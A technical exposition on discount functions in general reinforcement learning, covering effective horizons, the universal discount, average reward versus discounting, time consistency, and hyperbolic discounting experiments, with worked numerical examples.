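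With the two machines, the agent may choose either one, because each is best for infinitely many lifetimes. In the building example with the yield capped at 5, Hutter's limit gives the right policy: the agent builds until the yield reaches 5 and then harvests, as it should for every sufficiently long lifetime.

Without the cap, the agent builds forever and never harvests. Hutter's limit also fails in the postponement example. At every step, waiting is the best action for all sufficiently long lifetimes, so the agent always has a clear next action, but it waits forever and earns nothing.

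Hutter gave his own example, about work and holidays, to show that the limit can fail in this way. He stressed that the failure is not specific to AIXI, because an agent that knows its environment perfectly fails too. He conjectured that the limit leads to correct behaviour in what he called "weakly separable" environments, a loosely defined class that may exclude examples like this one, where rewards depend on actions taken a very long time before.

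### Environments with a bounded total reward

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a formal measure of machine intelligence that takes a weighted sum of an agent's expected total reward across many environments, with more weight on simpler ones. They included only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. This restriction gives every policy a finite value in every environment, so the agent doesn't need a lifetime or a discount function of its own. It also avoids de Blanc's problem, because the expected total can't exceed 1 either.

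The restriction excludes many simple tasks. For example, it rules out an endless series of chess games with a reward of 1 for every win, because an agent could keep winning forever. The designer must make later wins worth less. If a win in game n gives a reward of 1/2ⁿ, an agent that loses the first ten games can get less than a thousandth of the original maximum, however well it plays afterwards. If the rewards shrink more slowly, later games matter more. The designer therefore still has to decide how much the distant future counts, but does so when setting the rewards.

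A limit on the total reward also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. Hutter's postponement example satisfies this limit, since the agent receives at most one reward and that reward is less than 1. But whichever step the agent chooses for collecting the reward, it would get more by waiting one more step.

Limiting the reward at each step separately does prevent this. In 2003 Hutter favoured multiplying the reward at step k by 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the number k. These multipliers, which form a discount function, add up to no more than 1, so they must shrink towards zero. In the postponement example, the reward for stopping then also shrinks towards zero, so some finite step is the best one at which to stop.

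## Discount functions and how far ahead they look

An agent that lives forever can use a discount function to avoid comparing infinite totals, because the weights on distant rewards shrink towards zero. How quickly they shrink determines how far ahead the agent looks.

### Weights and remaining weight

The weights γₜ are never negative. Write Γₜ for the remaining weight at step t, which is the sum of γₜ and all later weights:

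Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …

Leike requires this sum to be finite, which rules out giving every step the weight 1. It also rules out the weights 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, because their sum grows without limit even though the weights shrink towards zero.

The value of a policy is its expected weighted sum of future rewards divided by Γₜ, which makes it a weighted average of those rewards. Dividing by Γₜ never changes which policy is best, because it scales every policy's total by the same factor, but it does matter for measuring how well an agent does in the long run. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), points out that without this division, the value of every policy in every environment would shrink to zero as the agent aged.

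With a fixed lifetime of m steps, the weights drop from 1 to 0 after step m. Γₜ is then m − t + 1, the number of steps left, and the value is the plain average of the remaining rewards.

An optimal policy exists if rewards are bounded, there are finitely many actions and percepts, and the discount weights have a finite sum, a result Leike credits to Lattimore and Hutter. This result is why a discounting agent in Hutter's postponement example has a best step at which to stop.

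### The effective horizon

Most discount functions never reach zero, so strictly speaking the agent's horizon is infinite. In practice, rewards beyond some point have too little weight to make much difference. Leike defines the ε-effective horizon at step t as the smallest number of steps k for which

Γₜ₊ₖ ÷ Γₜ ≤ ε

For example, if ε is 0.01, all but 1% of the remaining weight lies within the next k steps. Hutter uses ε = ½, which gives the number of steps that hold half the remaining weight. We'll call this the half-weight horizon.

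The same ratio tells us how much value we can miss by looking only a limited distance ahead. Suppose we ignore all rewards from step m onwards. Each of these rewards is between 0 and 1, so together they add at least 0 and at most γₘ + γₘ₊₁ + … = Γₘ to the weighted sum. After we divide by Γₜ, the error in the value is at most

Γₘ ÷ Γₜ

This bound holds for every policy, in every environment and after every history.

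An agent that chooses the policy with the largest shortened sum also loses at most Γₘ ÷ Γₜ compared with the optimal policy. The optimal policy's shortened sum is at most Γₘ ÷ Γₜ below its full value, and the agent's shortened sum is at least as large. Rewards are never negative, so the ignored ones can only add to what the agent gets.

### How the horizon changes with age

Geometric discounting, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, gives step t the weight γᵗ for some fixed γ below 1. The total weight from step t onward is γᵗ ÷ (1 − γ), so the share that lies more than k steps ahead is γᵏ, whatever the agent's age. Setting γᵏ equal to ½ gives a half-weight horizon of ln 2 ÷ ln(1/γ), which we round up to a whole number of steps. This is 14 steps for γ = 0.95, 69 for γ = 0.99 and 693 for γ = 0.999.

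Now suppose step t has weight 1/(t(t + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so when we add up the weights from step t onwards, everything cancels except 1/t. This remaining weight is half as large at step 2t, so the half-weight horizon at age t is exactly t steps.

The table compares these two discount functions with several others that Hutter and Leike discuss.

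| Discount function | Weight of step t | Remaining weight Γₜ | Half-weight horizon at step t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − t + 1 | (m − t + 1)/2 |
| Geometric | γᵗ | γᵗ/(1 − γ) | ln 2 ÷ ln(1/γ) |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√t)/√t | about 2e^(−√t) | about 1.4√t |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t + 1)) | 1/t | t |
| Power, with β above 1 | t^(−β) | about t^(1−β)/(β − 1) | about (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1) · t |
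| Harmonic-type | 1/(t ln² t), from t = 2 | about 1/ln t | about t² |

An agent's horizon shrinks with age if its lifetime is finite, stays the same under geometric weights, and grows under the other weights. Under power weights, it grows much faster the closer the exponent β is to 1. The half-weight horizon is about 0.4 times the agent's age when β is 3, three times its age when β is 1.5, and over a thousand times its age when β is 1.1.

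Two discount functions with the same half-weight horizon can still give the distant future very different weight. At age 69, an agent with quadratic weights and one with geometric weights (γ = 0.99) both have a half-weight horizon of 69 steps. To cover 99% of the remaining weight, the geometric agent has to look 459 steps ahead and the quadratic agent 6,831. With harmonic-type weights, an agent of the same age would have to look about 69 to the power 100 steps ahead. Keeping the truncation error small therefore requires planning much further ahead when the weights shrink slowly, even if half the weight lies close by.

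### The universal discount

In 2003, Hutter favoured the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs k. He called the discount it defines the universal discount. Its effective horizon grows faster than any computable function of the agent's age.

The horizon is so long because some enormous numbers have very short programs. A program for 10 to the power n can compute n and then raise 10 to that power, so it is barely longer than a program for n. Let N be the largest number that any program of at most n bits can output. The weight of step N is at least 2^(−n), so the remaining weight can't fall below 2^(−n) until after step N. As n increases, N grows faster than any computable function.

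Hutter favoured the weight 2^(−K(k)) because it lets the designer make the agent less patient. This weight is at least a constant multiple of any computable discount function, so a designer who wants geometric discounting can get it by making later rewards smaller. The designer cannot do the reverse with bounded rewards, because making an agent with γ = 0.99 weight the distant future as heavily as a quadratic agent does would require rewards that grow almost exponentially.

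However, K(k) is not computable, so no program can calculate these weights exactly. Leike assumes throughout that the discount function is computable, which excludes the universal discount. The weights also vary sharply between neighbouring steps, and it's hard to see why a designer would want that. An agent that used them would care far more about its reward at step 10¹⁰⁰ than at almost any nearby step, because 10¹⁰⁰ is so easy to describe.

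### Choosing a time scale

Choosing γ in geometric discounting also fixes how far ahead the agent looks, so Hutter calls it an illusion that this kind of discounting removes the need to choose a lifetime m or a horizon h. As he wrote in his 2003 paper, "Every damping introduces a time scale." For any effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. In his example, a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

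Hutter recommended quadratic weights in 2006 because they don't require a fixed time scale of this kind. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004 of the same reward now, however old the agent is. With quadratic weights, that fraction is about 0.0001 when the agent is 10 steps old, 0.25 at 1,000 steps and 0.98 at 100,000. The agent becomes more patient as it gets older, and the designer doesn't have to decide in advance how patient it will eventually be.

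With quadratic weights, how far ahead an agent looks in seconds also doesn't depend on the length of a time step. If an engineer divides each second into 1,000 steps instead of 100, an agent with a fixed γ will look only a tenth as far ahead in seconds, while an agent with quadratic weights will look as far ahead as before at any given age in seconds.

Hutter adds that people aged k seem to plan at most about k years ahead. Few eighty-year-olds plan eighty years ahead, so the comparison is loose at best.

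The main weakness of quadratic weights is that they make a young agent very short-sighted. At step 1, half of all the weight is on that single step. Suppose the agent then finds a button that gives a reward of 1 now and nothing ever again. If it leaves the button alone, it gets nothing now but 0.9 at every later step. Pressing has a value of 0.5 and leaving has a value of 0.45, so the agent presses the button and loses all later reward. For a geometric agent with γ = 0.99, pressing has a value of 0.01 and leaving has a value of 0.891, so it leaves the button alone. A quadratic agent would do the same if it found the button at step 100, but it may have made an irreversible mistake before then.

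A designer could fix this by starting the count at step 100 instead of step 1. The agent would then begin with a half-weight horizon of 100 steps, but the designer would have chosen a time scale after all. The choice of exponent also needs a justification. Hutter argued in 2003 that the ratio of horizon to age should be neither very large nor very small, because an extreme ratio would have to be explained.

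In an MDP, geometric weights allow an optimal policy that depends only on the state, so learning methods can estimate one value for each state or state-action pair. With other weights, as Hutter notes, the optimal policy generally changes with time. Geometric weights are also exactly right if the agent survives each step with a constant probability γ. They are reasonable if the designer knows roughly how long actions take to have their effects, as in tic-tac-toe, where a program doesn't need to look further ahead as it gets older.

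### Discounted value and average reward

Average reward also avoids a time scale, but it ignores anything that happens in a finite stretch of time. Hutter (2006) examines when average reward agrees with discounting in the long run. He takes an infinite sequence of rewards and compares the average of the first m rewards, as m grows, with the discounted value of the rewards from step k onwards, as k grows. The discount function stays fixed as the agent ages.

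Hutter proved that if both measurements converge, their limits are equal. The theorem holds for every bounded sequence of rewards, so the environment doesn't have to be an MDP or free of traps. It also holds for every discount function that has a finite sum and never gives a later step more weight than an earlier one.

The theorem concerns one sequence of rewards at a time, so it doesn't imply that the same policy maximises both discounted value and average reward. An impatient agent may choose a policy with a poor average reward, and if its discounted value converges, it will converge to that poor average.

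Often only one of the limits exists. Suppose the rewards alternate between 1 and 0. Their average tends to ½. With geometric weights, the value is 1/(1 + γ) just before a reward of 1 and γ/(1 + γ) just before a reward of 0, so it alternates forever and has no limit. With γ = 0.5, these values are ⅔ and ⅓.

The swings are larger if the runs get longer, as in one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average is still ½, because each run becomes short compared with everything before it. But a geometric agent has a fixed effective horizon, and the runs eventually become much longer than that. The agent's value is then close to 1 at the start of a long run of 1s and close to 0 at the start of a long run of 0s.

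If each run is twice as long as the last, the average keeps moving between ⅓ and ⅔. Harmonic-type weights still give a limit, because the agent's horizon grows faster than the runs do.

| Rewards | Average | Geometric value | Quadratic value | Harmonic-type value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | ½ | Alternates | ½ | ½ |
| Runs that lengthen by one | ½ | Swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | ½ | ½ |
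| Runs that double in length | Swings between ⅓ and ⅔ | Swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | Swings between ⅓ and ⅔ | ½ |

The relationship between the average and the discounted value depends on how fast the horizon grows relative to the agent's age. Hutter measures this with the ratio Γₖ/γₖ, the remaining weight divided by the current weight. If this ratio grows at least in proportion to k, the discounted value converges whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to k, the average converges whenever the discounted value does. Power weights meet both conditions, so for them either both limits exist or neither does.

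We can see why a long horizon helps by building the discount function from flat layers, each giving equal weight to every step from k to some later step j. This is possible because the weights never increase. The discounted value is then a mixture of sums of rewards from step k to step j. If the average reward has settled and j is much larger than k, each sum is close to the average times the number of steps. If the horizon is short, most layers end soon after step k, and the average over the agent's whole life gives little information about those few steps.

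The theorem fails if weights can increase. For example, if the rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the discount function gives no weight to the steps with reward 1, the discounted value is always 0 while the average reward is ½. The weights of the universal discount also rise and fall, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Raising γ towards 1

A geometric agent becomes more far-sighted as we raise γ towards 1. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, there is a critical value γ* below 1 such that a single policy is optimal in every state for every γ from γ* up to 1. This policy is called *Blackwell-optimal*, after the statistician David Blackwell, and it also achieves the highest possible average reward.

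The critical value exists because a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the state alone. In any state, each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either equal for every γ or cross only finitely many times. Above the last crossing, the ranking of the policies no longer changes.

In the building example from earlier, an agent can either harvest its current yield or raise the yield by 1. If the yield is capped at 5, an agent with a yield of 4 can harvest 4 at every step, or skip one harvest and then collect 5 at every step. Skipping is better if 5γ > 4, which means γ > 0.8. The earlier increases in yield are worthwhile at lower values of γ, so for every γ above 0.8, the optimal policy is to build until the yield reaches 5 and then harvest.

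Average reward alone gives the agent no reason to start building immediately. The Blackwell-optimal policy also accounts for the distant future, but it starts immediately because any delay lowers the discounted value.

γ* depends on the environment. If the cap on the yield is 1,000 instead of 5, γ must be above 0.999 for the agent to build all the way up. An agent that doesn't know the cap can't know how large γ needs to be.

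Environments with infinitely many states may have no critical value of γ. In the postponement example, the agent's only reward is (k − 1)/k for stopping at step k. With γ = 0.99, the optimal choice is to stop at step 10 and receive 0.9. With γ = 0.9999, it is to stop at step 100 and receive 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the best stopping step gets later without bound, and the limit of these policies never stops. Hutter concludes that we would have to fix γ below 1 in advance, with no clear way to choose it.

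### The case against discounting in continuing tasks

A continuing task, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature in a data centre, doesn't break up into separate episodes. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting is the wrong objective for such tasks when the agent uses function approximation. An agent that uses function approximation represents its policy compactly, for instance with a neural network, because there are too many states to list an action for each one.

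In the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in *any* state. A finite MDP always has such a policy, but a compact representation may not be able to express it. We then want the best policy the agent can express. Naik and colleagues object that there may be no single best one, because one expressible policy may have a higher value in some states and another in others.

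Suppose an agent cannot tell two states, A and B, apart, so it must always take the same action in both. Action x gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, while action y gives 0 in A and 1 in B. Whatever the agent does, the next state is A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. With γ = 0.5, the total discounted reward from state A is 1.7 for always taking x and 0.3 for always taking y. From state B, it is 0.7 for x and 1.3 for y, so neither policy is better from both states. Under average reward, x is better from either state, because it earns 0.7 per step and y earns 0.3.

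One way to rank the policies is to average their discounted values over the states, which requires choosing a weight for each state. Naik and colleagues reject basing the weights on where the agent starts, because an agent with an endless life may never return to those states. A more natural choice is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run. The ranking is then the same as for average reward, and γ has no effect on it.

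This holds because, if we pick a random moment late in the agent's life, its expected reward at that moment and at every later one equals its average reward. Any weighted average of these expected rewards therefore equals the average reward too. For example, the discounted value of the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … is 1/(1 + γ) starting from a 1 and γ/(1 + γ) starting from a 0, and the mean of these two values is always ½.

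Ordinary discounted algorithms do not necessarily maximise average reward. Methods such as Q-learning choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, and this choice depends on γ. In an example from Naik and colleagues, the agent can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a reward of 2 on the fifth step. Suppose it returns to the same choice after five steps either way. Going right earns twice as much per step, but the agent will choose it only if 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.84. If the trip took 100 steps instead of five, γ would have to be above about 0.993.

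Naik and colleagues accept that a γ above the critical value would solve this problem in a finite MDP, but they raise two practical objections. The critical value depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which the agent doesn't know in advance, and most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

Part of the instability comes from the size of the values. In the five-step example with γ = 0.9, always going right is worth about 3.2, and going left once lowers this by about 0.3, or 10%. With γ = 0.999, always going right is worth about 399, and going left once lowers this by about 1, or 0.25%. A neural network that estimates these values must therefore be much more precise with the higher γ to choose the right action. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) similarly states that raising γ works best if the gaps between actions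 are large.

The conceptual objection is strongest when γ is well below 1. In the example with states A and B, always taking x is better in both states when γ is above about 0.71. More generally, if the long-run average reward doesn't depend on where the agent starts, a policy with a higher average will have a higher discounted value in every state once γ is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the two policies, and a neural network can represent so many policies that there may be no single γ close enough to 1 for every pair.

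### Discounting as a tool for maximising average reward

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) judges agents by their average reward, but all the algorithms it tests use discounting. It justifies this choice on the grounds that researchers understand these algorithms better, and that they approximately maximise average reward when γ is close to 1. This reasoning answers the practical objection more than the conceptual one, since the paper already accepts average reward as the measure of success.

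*A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) also solves a discounted problem with a carefully chosen γ. It relies on a bound on the difference between the best average reward and the best discounted value that shrinks as γ approaches 1. Naik and colleagues object to using γ to define the goal, but they don't rule out approaches like this one, where discounting is part of the algorithm.

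Some algorithms don't use discounting. A simple average-reward learner keeps a running estimate of its average reward and moves it slightly towards each new reward. It subtracts this estimate from each reward to learn how much more or less than the average it can expect to collect from each state. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) explains that the learner needs these differences because the average alone doesn't show which states are better than others.

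*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) adapts a popular discounted algorithm in this way and describes γ as a typically "unphysical" parameter that researchers have to tune. *EVAL* (2025) reports that earlier studies found average-reward algorithms superior to discounted ones at controlling simulated robots. Economists have started to use the approach too. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites Naik and colleagues' argument as its reason for having its pricing algorithms maximise average reward.

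Deep learning still has far fewer average-reward algorithms than discounted ones, and both *EVAL* and *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* describe new combinations of methods. The evidence so far suggests that average reward is a workable objective for continuing tasks, but it doesn't show that discounted algorithms with a well-chosen γ generally do worse.

All of this work assumes that the average exists, and usually that it is the same wherever the agent starts. General reinforcement learning doesn't make these assumptions. Hutter objects that they don't hold in the real world, because some losses, such as losing an arm, are permanent. Suppose every policy eventually leads to a trap with no further reward, but one policy avoids it for ten steps and another for a million, each earning 1 per step until then. Both policies have an average reward of 0. With γ = 0.99, the first has a value of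 about 0.1 and the second a value of almost 1.

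## Which discount functions let an agent keep its plans

Lattimore and Hutter describe a pattern from psychological experiments in which many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When they face the same choice 30 days later, many reverse their preference and would rather have $100 that day than $110 the next.

The economist Robert Strotz analysed such changes of mind in 1955. An agent is time-consistent if it never wants to depart from its earlier optimal plan merely because time has passed. A time-consistent agent can still change course after learning something new, because a complete plan specifies what to do for everything the agent might learn.

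Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human choices, gives a reward d days away the weight 1/(1 + κd), where κ sets how impatient the agent is. Suppose κ = 0.2 and the agent can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. It takes the $100, because the $110 is worth only about $92 to it today. Thirty days earlier, the $100 is worth $14.29 and the $110 is worth $15.28, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. It changes its mind when the $100 is five days away. An agent with geometric discounting never changes its mind, because it always gives each day γ times the weight of the day before. It prefers the $110 if γ is above about 0.91, whether the $100 is 30 days away or available now.

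### Sliding weights and fixed weights

The weight an agent gives a reward can depend on the step k at which the agent calculates and the step t at which the reward arrives. If the weight depends only on the delay, t − k, rewards with the same delay get the same weight whatever the current step. If it depends only on t, a reward that arrives on a given date, or at a given age of the agent, keeps the same weight whenever the agent calculates.

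The same list of discount weights can produce very different agents. If the quadratic weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on are fixed to an agent's age, it gives step t the weight 1/(t(t + 1)) throughout its life and becomes more patient as it gets older. If the weights instead slide forward with the agent, it always gives half of its total weight to the current step.

Suppose both agents must choose at step 10 between a reward of 0.5 immediately and a reward of 1 at step 11. At step 1, both give step 11 five-sixths of the weight of step 10, so both plan to wait. At step 10, the agent with fixed weights still uses this ratio and waits. The agent with sliding weights now gives step 11 only a third of the weight of step 10, so it takes the 0.5.

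### The condition for consistency

Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, at each step k, the discount weights it gives the remaining steps are a positive constant times the weights it gave those same steps at the start. The constant may differ from one k to the next.

Proportional weights are sufficient because multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number. The ranking of the policies stays the same, so the agent has no reason to change its plan.

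Proportional weights are also necessary to guarantee that an agent keeps its plans. If the weights are not proportional, the relative weight of some two future steps changes as the agent ages. We can then offer the agent a choice between a reward at one step and a reward at the other, with sizes that make it change its mind. For the sliding quadratic agent above, the relative weight of step 11 fell from 5/6 to 1/3. Any two rewards whose ratio lies between these values, such as rewards of 0.5 and 1, make the agent abandon its plan.

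Geometric weights are the only consistent sliding weights, a result that Lattimore and Hutter credit to Strotz. Let wⱼ be the weight on a reward j steps away. The agent weights steps 2, 3, 4, … by w₁, w₂, w₃, … at step 1 and by w₀, w₁, w₂, … at step 2. Consistency requires these two lists to be proportional, so the ratios w₁/w₀, w₂/w₁, w₃/w₂, … must all equal the same number γ. Therefore wⱼ = γʲw₀.

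If the weights don't have to slide, the designer can choose any list of weights, one per time step, and the agent will be consistent if it uses that list all its life. The only other consistent agents are those that rescale the whole list from one time step to another.

| Discounting | Weight that an agent at step k gives to step t | Consistent in every environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | Yes |
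| Geometric | γ^(t−k) | Yes |
| Power, fixed to age | t^(−β) | Yes |
| Power, sliding | (t − k + 1)^(−β) | No |
| Hyperbolic, sliding | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |
| Moving horizon h | 1 for the next h steps, then 0 | No |

Hutter points out that an agent can't consistently adjust γ as it gets older. Suppose it discounts all future rewards with γ = 0.9 until it reaches step 100, and with γ = 0.99 from then on. At step 50, it prefers a reward of 0.95 at step 110 to a reward of 1 at step 111. After step 100, it prefers the reward of 1.

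The designer can avoid this problem by building the change into a single list of weights. If the weights fall by 10% per step up to step 100 and by 1% per step afterwards, the agent already accounts at step 50 for how patient it will be at step 110. Quadratic weights fixed to the agent's age make it more patient gradually.

### Always planning to stop at the next step

In Hutter's postponement example, an agent's only reward is (k − 1)/k for stopping at step k, and inconsistent weights can leave it with no reward at all. Suppose the agent always counts only the rewards at the current step and the next. At step 5, stopping gives 0.8 and stopping at step 6 gives about 0.83, so it waits and plans to stop at step 6. At step 6, it can get about 0.86 by waiting until step 7, so it waits again. Waiting is better by this comparison at every step, so the agent never stops and earns nothing. A longer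 moving horizon has the same effect, because the best plan is always to stop at the last step that counts.

A geometric agent prefers stopping at step k + 1 to stopping at step k if

γ · k/(k + 1) > (k − 1)/k

which simplifies to k² < 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this holds for k = 1, 2 and 3 but not for k = 4. The agent therefore plans from the start to stop at step 4, and when it gets there, it stops and receives 0.75. With γ = 0.99, the two sides are equal at k = 10, so stopping at step 10 is exactly as good as stopping at step 11. It doesn't matter which of the two the agent chooses, and it will not wait beyond step 11.

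A moving horizon can also do much less damage. In the building example, an agent can either harvest its current yield or raise the yield by 1. An agent that always counts only the next ten steps first plans to start harvesting at step 5, but it keeps building until its yield reaches 9 and then harvests forever. It earns only 27 in the first ten steps instead of the 36 it planned. Over twenty steps, however, it earns 117, close to the maximum of 121.

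Lattimore and Hutter note that a moving horizon rarely seems to cause serious inconsistency in game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth, presumably because few strategic games reward endless postponement.

### When small inconsistencies are harmless

A computer can't store most weights exactly, so rounding errors make even a geometric agent slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter proved that such small errors do little harm. They measure the loss from replanning at every step as how much less the agent's actual behaviour is worth than its original plan, with both valued using its weights at step 1.

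To state their bound, we need a distance between the weights at two different steps. We take the absolute difference between the two weights on each step that still lies ahead and add these differences up. Let t be the first step from which the original plan's remaining value, under the step-1 weights, is at most ε. The loss is then at most the sum of

- ε,
- the distance between the weights at steps 1 and t, and
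- the distances between the weights at each pair of consecutive steps up to t.

Many small changes can still add up. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that gives no weight to the current step and a small weight δ to every later step before step t. From one step to the next, only one of the weights that matter changes, and only by δ. The agent can start a stream of rewards whenever it likes, and the stream is slightly better if it starts later. Because the agent ignores the current reward, it loses nothing it cares about by waiting, so it keeps waiting. It ends up with a single reward instead of the long stream it had planned, and its loss is almost as large as the bound allows.

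The theorem also applies to searches that stop at a fixed depth. When a geometric agent that looks H steps ahead moves forward one step, one new step enters its calculation, with only γᴴ times the weight of the step it has just left. If full reward forever is worth 1, the bound on the loss is less than 2γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.73 for a depth of 100, which is almost no guarantee, but about 0.013 for a depth of 500 and less than 0.0001 for a depth of 1,000. For a moving horizon without discounting, the new step has as much weight as every other, so increasing the depth doesn't remove the inconsistency.

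Discounting can stop an agent from postponing forever even if its search is shallow. In the postponement example, an agent with γ = 0.9 that looks only at the current step and the next one stops at step 4, because the reward of 0.75 available now is greater than the discounted value of waiting one more step, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

### A game against one's future selves

An agent that knows its weights will change can take this into account. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses one action and judges the result by the weights of its own step.

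In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, or it can take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and nothing afterwards, or 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1, the agent's weights on the three steps are 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, its weights on steps 2 and 3 are 3 and 1.

| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
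|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

At step 1, the best plan is to continue and then be patient, which is worth 9. But at step 2, the agent will prefer the immediate 3, so continuing is worth only 5. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 at step 1, for a value of 8. If it could bind itself to be patient, it would get 9, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1 unit of value to be able to do so.

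The agent can find such choices by backward induction, provided it evaluates each action with the weights of the step at which it will take that action. The resulting plan is *subgame-perfect*, meaning that after every history, the agent at that step can't do better by changing only its current action.

If the interaction never ends, backward induction has no last step to start from. Lattimore and Hutter first set every reward after step n to zero, so that it can start at step n, and then let n grow. From the resulting plans, they pick a sequence in which longer and longer initial stretches agree, and they prove that its limit is subgame-perfect. Taking a limit like this failed in the undiscounted postponement example, where it gave an agent that never stops. It works here because Lattimore and Hutter assume that rewards far enough away contribute almost nothing to the value at any given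 step.

An agent may have several subgame-perfect plans, and some may be better than others. Suppose that, in a version of the postponement example, stopping gives ½ at step 1, ⅔ at step 2, ¾ at step 3 and so on, and the agent counts only rewards at the current step and the next. It should wait if it expects to stop at the next step, because the reward will be larger, and stop if it expects to wait at the next step, because waiting now would then bring it nothing within the two steps it counts. Every subgame-perfect plan therefore alternates between stopping and waiting. An agent that would stop at odd steps gets ½ at step 1, while one that would stop at even steps gets ⅔ at step 2.

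Both results are much better than never stopping, but a reward close to 1 was available. The theory also doesn't determine which plan the agent will follow. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the player at step 1 could choose the better plan because it moves first. They see the problem as another reason to use consistent weights.

A subgame-perfect agent can also become more willing to continue when a later reward shrinks. Suppose that, in the example with three steps, the tempting reward at step 2 is 1 instead of 3. The agent at step 2 will now be patient, so continuing is worth 9 at step 1, and the agent continues instead of taking the reward of 4. An ordinary maximiser would never respond this way. Lattimore and Hutter use this pair of cases to prove that some subgame-perfect plans don't maximise discounted reward for any fixed list of weights.

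The approach also requires the agent to know exactly how its weights will change at every future step. An agent that wrongly believes it is consistent picks the best plan at each step, as the agent that always counts two steps did.

### Procrastination in a simulated agent

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues looked for these effects in a simulation. Their agent knew its environment exactly, so uncertainty could not explain its behaviour. At each step, it could take a reward of 4 or advance along a path that gave no reward until the sixth step, which gave 1,000. If it left the path early, it had to start again. The agent planned by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead, or seven in the runs with power discounting.

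Each run lasted 200 steps. An agent that always took the small reward collected 792, and one that always followed the path collected 33,000. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if the agent had planned a different action for that step one step earlier.

With geometric discounting, the agent never acted inconsistently. It took only small rewards for γ up to 0.4 and followed the path for γ of 0.6 or more. At 0.5, it switched erratically between the two, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to inaccurate sampling.

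The experiments with hyperbolic weights used eleven values of κ from 1 to 3. The agent was consistent for ten of them, but at κ = 1.8, all 200 of its actions were inconsistent. At every step, it planned to take one more small reward and then set off along the path, but it never set off. Its total reward was 792.

Hyperbolic weights produce this behaviour if κ is large enough. With κ = 10, a ten-step plan that follows the path immediately is worth about 19.8, and a plan that takes one small reward first is worth about 20.5. The agent therefore plans to start at the next step, but at that step the two values will be the same as before.

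However, the values of κ that Lamont and colleagues report don't fit the formula they give. By that formula, an agent with any κ between 1 and 3 should set off along the path at once, and a larger κ should make it less patient. In their results, a larger κ made the agent more patient. It took the small rewards when κ was below 1.8 and followed the path when κ was above 1.8.

Lamont and colleagues also tried power weights with β = 1.01 and found no inconsistent actions. The agent took only small rewards for about 100 steps, then followed the path some of the time, and eventually always followed it, collecting 15,412 in total. They attribute this to a horizon that grows with age. But at step 1, these weights make the reward of 1,000 worth about 164 and six small rewards worth less than 10, so an exact planner would follow the path from the beginning. The long delay probably came from the sampling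 or from how the weights were programmed. The experiment illustrates procrastination well, but it is weak evidence about which parameter values cause it.

### Hyperbolic discounting in learning systems

Most learning algorithms discount the value of the next situation by the same factor γ at every step, which doesn't work for hyperbolic weights. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) found a practical way around this in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. They wanted an agent that discounts as humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons do in many experiments, although researchers dispute how accurate the hyperbolic model is.

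Averaging the geometric weight γʲ over all values of γ between 0 and 1 gives exactly the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + j). Fedus and colleagues therefore trained a single neural network to estimate values for many discount factors at once and combined the estimates into an approximately hyperbolic value. The same method can approximate many other discount functions by changing how much each discount factor contributes.

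They also found that training a network to predict rewards over several horizons often improved on Rainbow, a strong learning agent for Atari video games. This improvement had little to do with hyperbolic discounting. A good score for a hyperbolic agent of this kind is therefore not enough to show that hyperbolic discounting helps, because the additional predictions may be responsible.

The combined value depends on the situation but not on the time, so the agent restarts its hyperbolic discounting at every step. Because it always measures delay from the current step, it can keep changing its plans. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) instead measures delay from the start of the task. The best action then depends on how much time has passed as well as on the situation.

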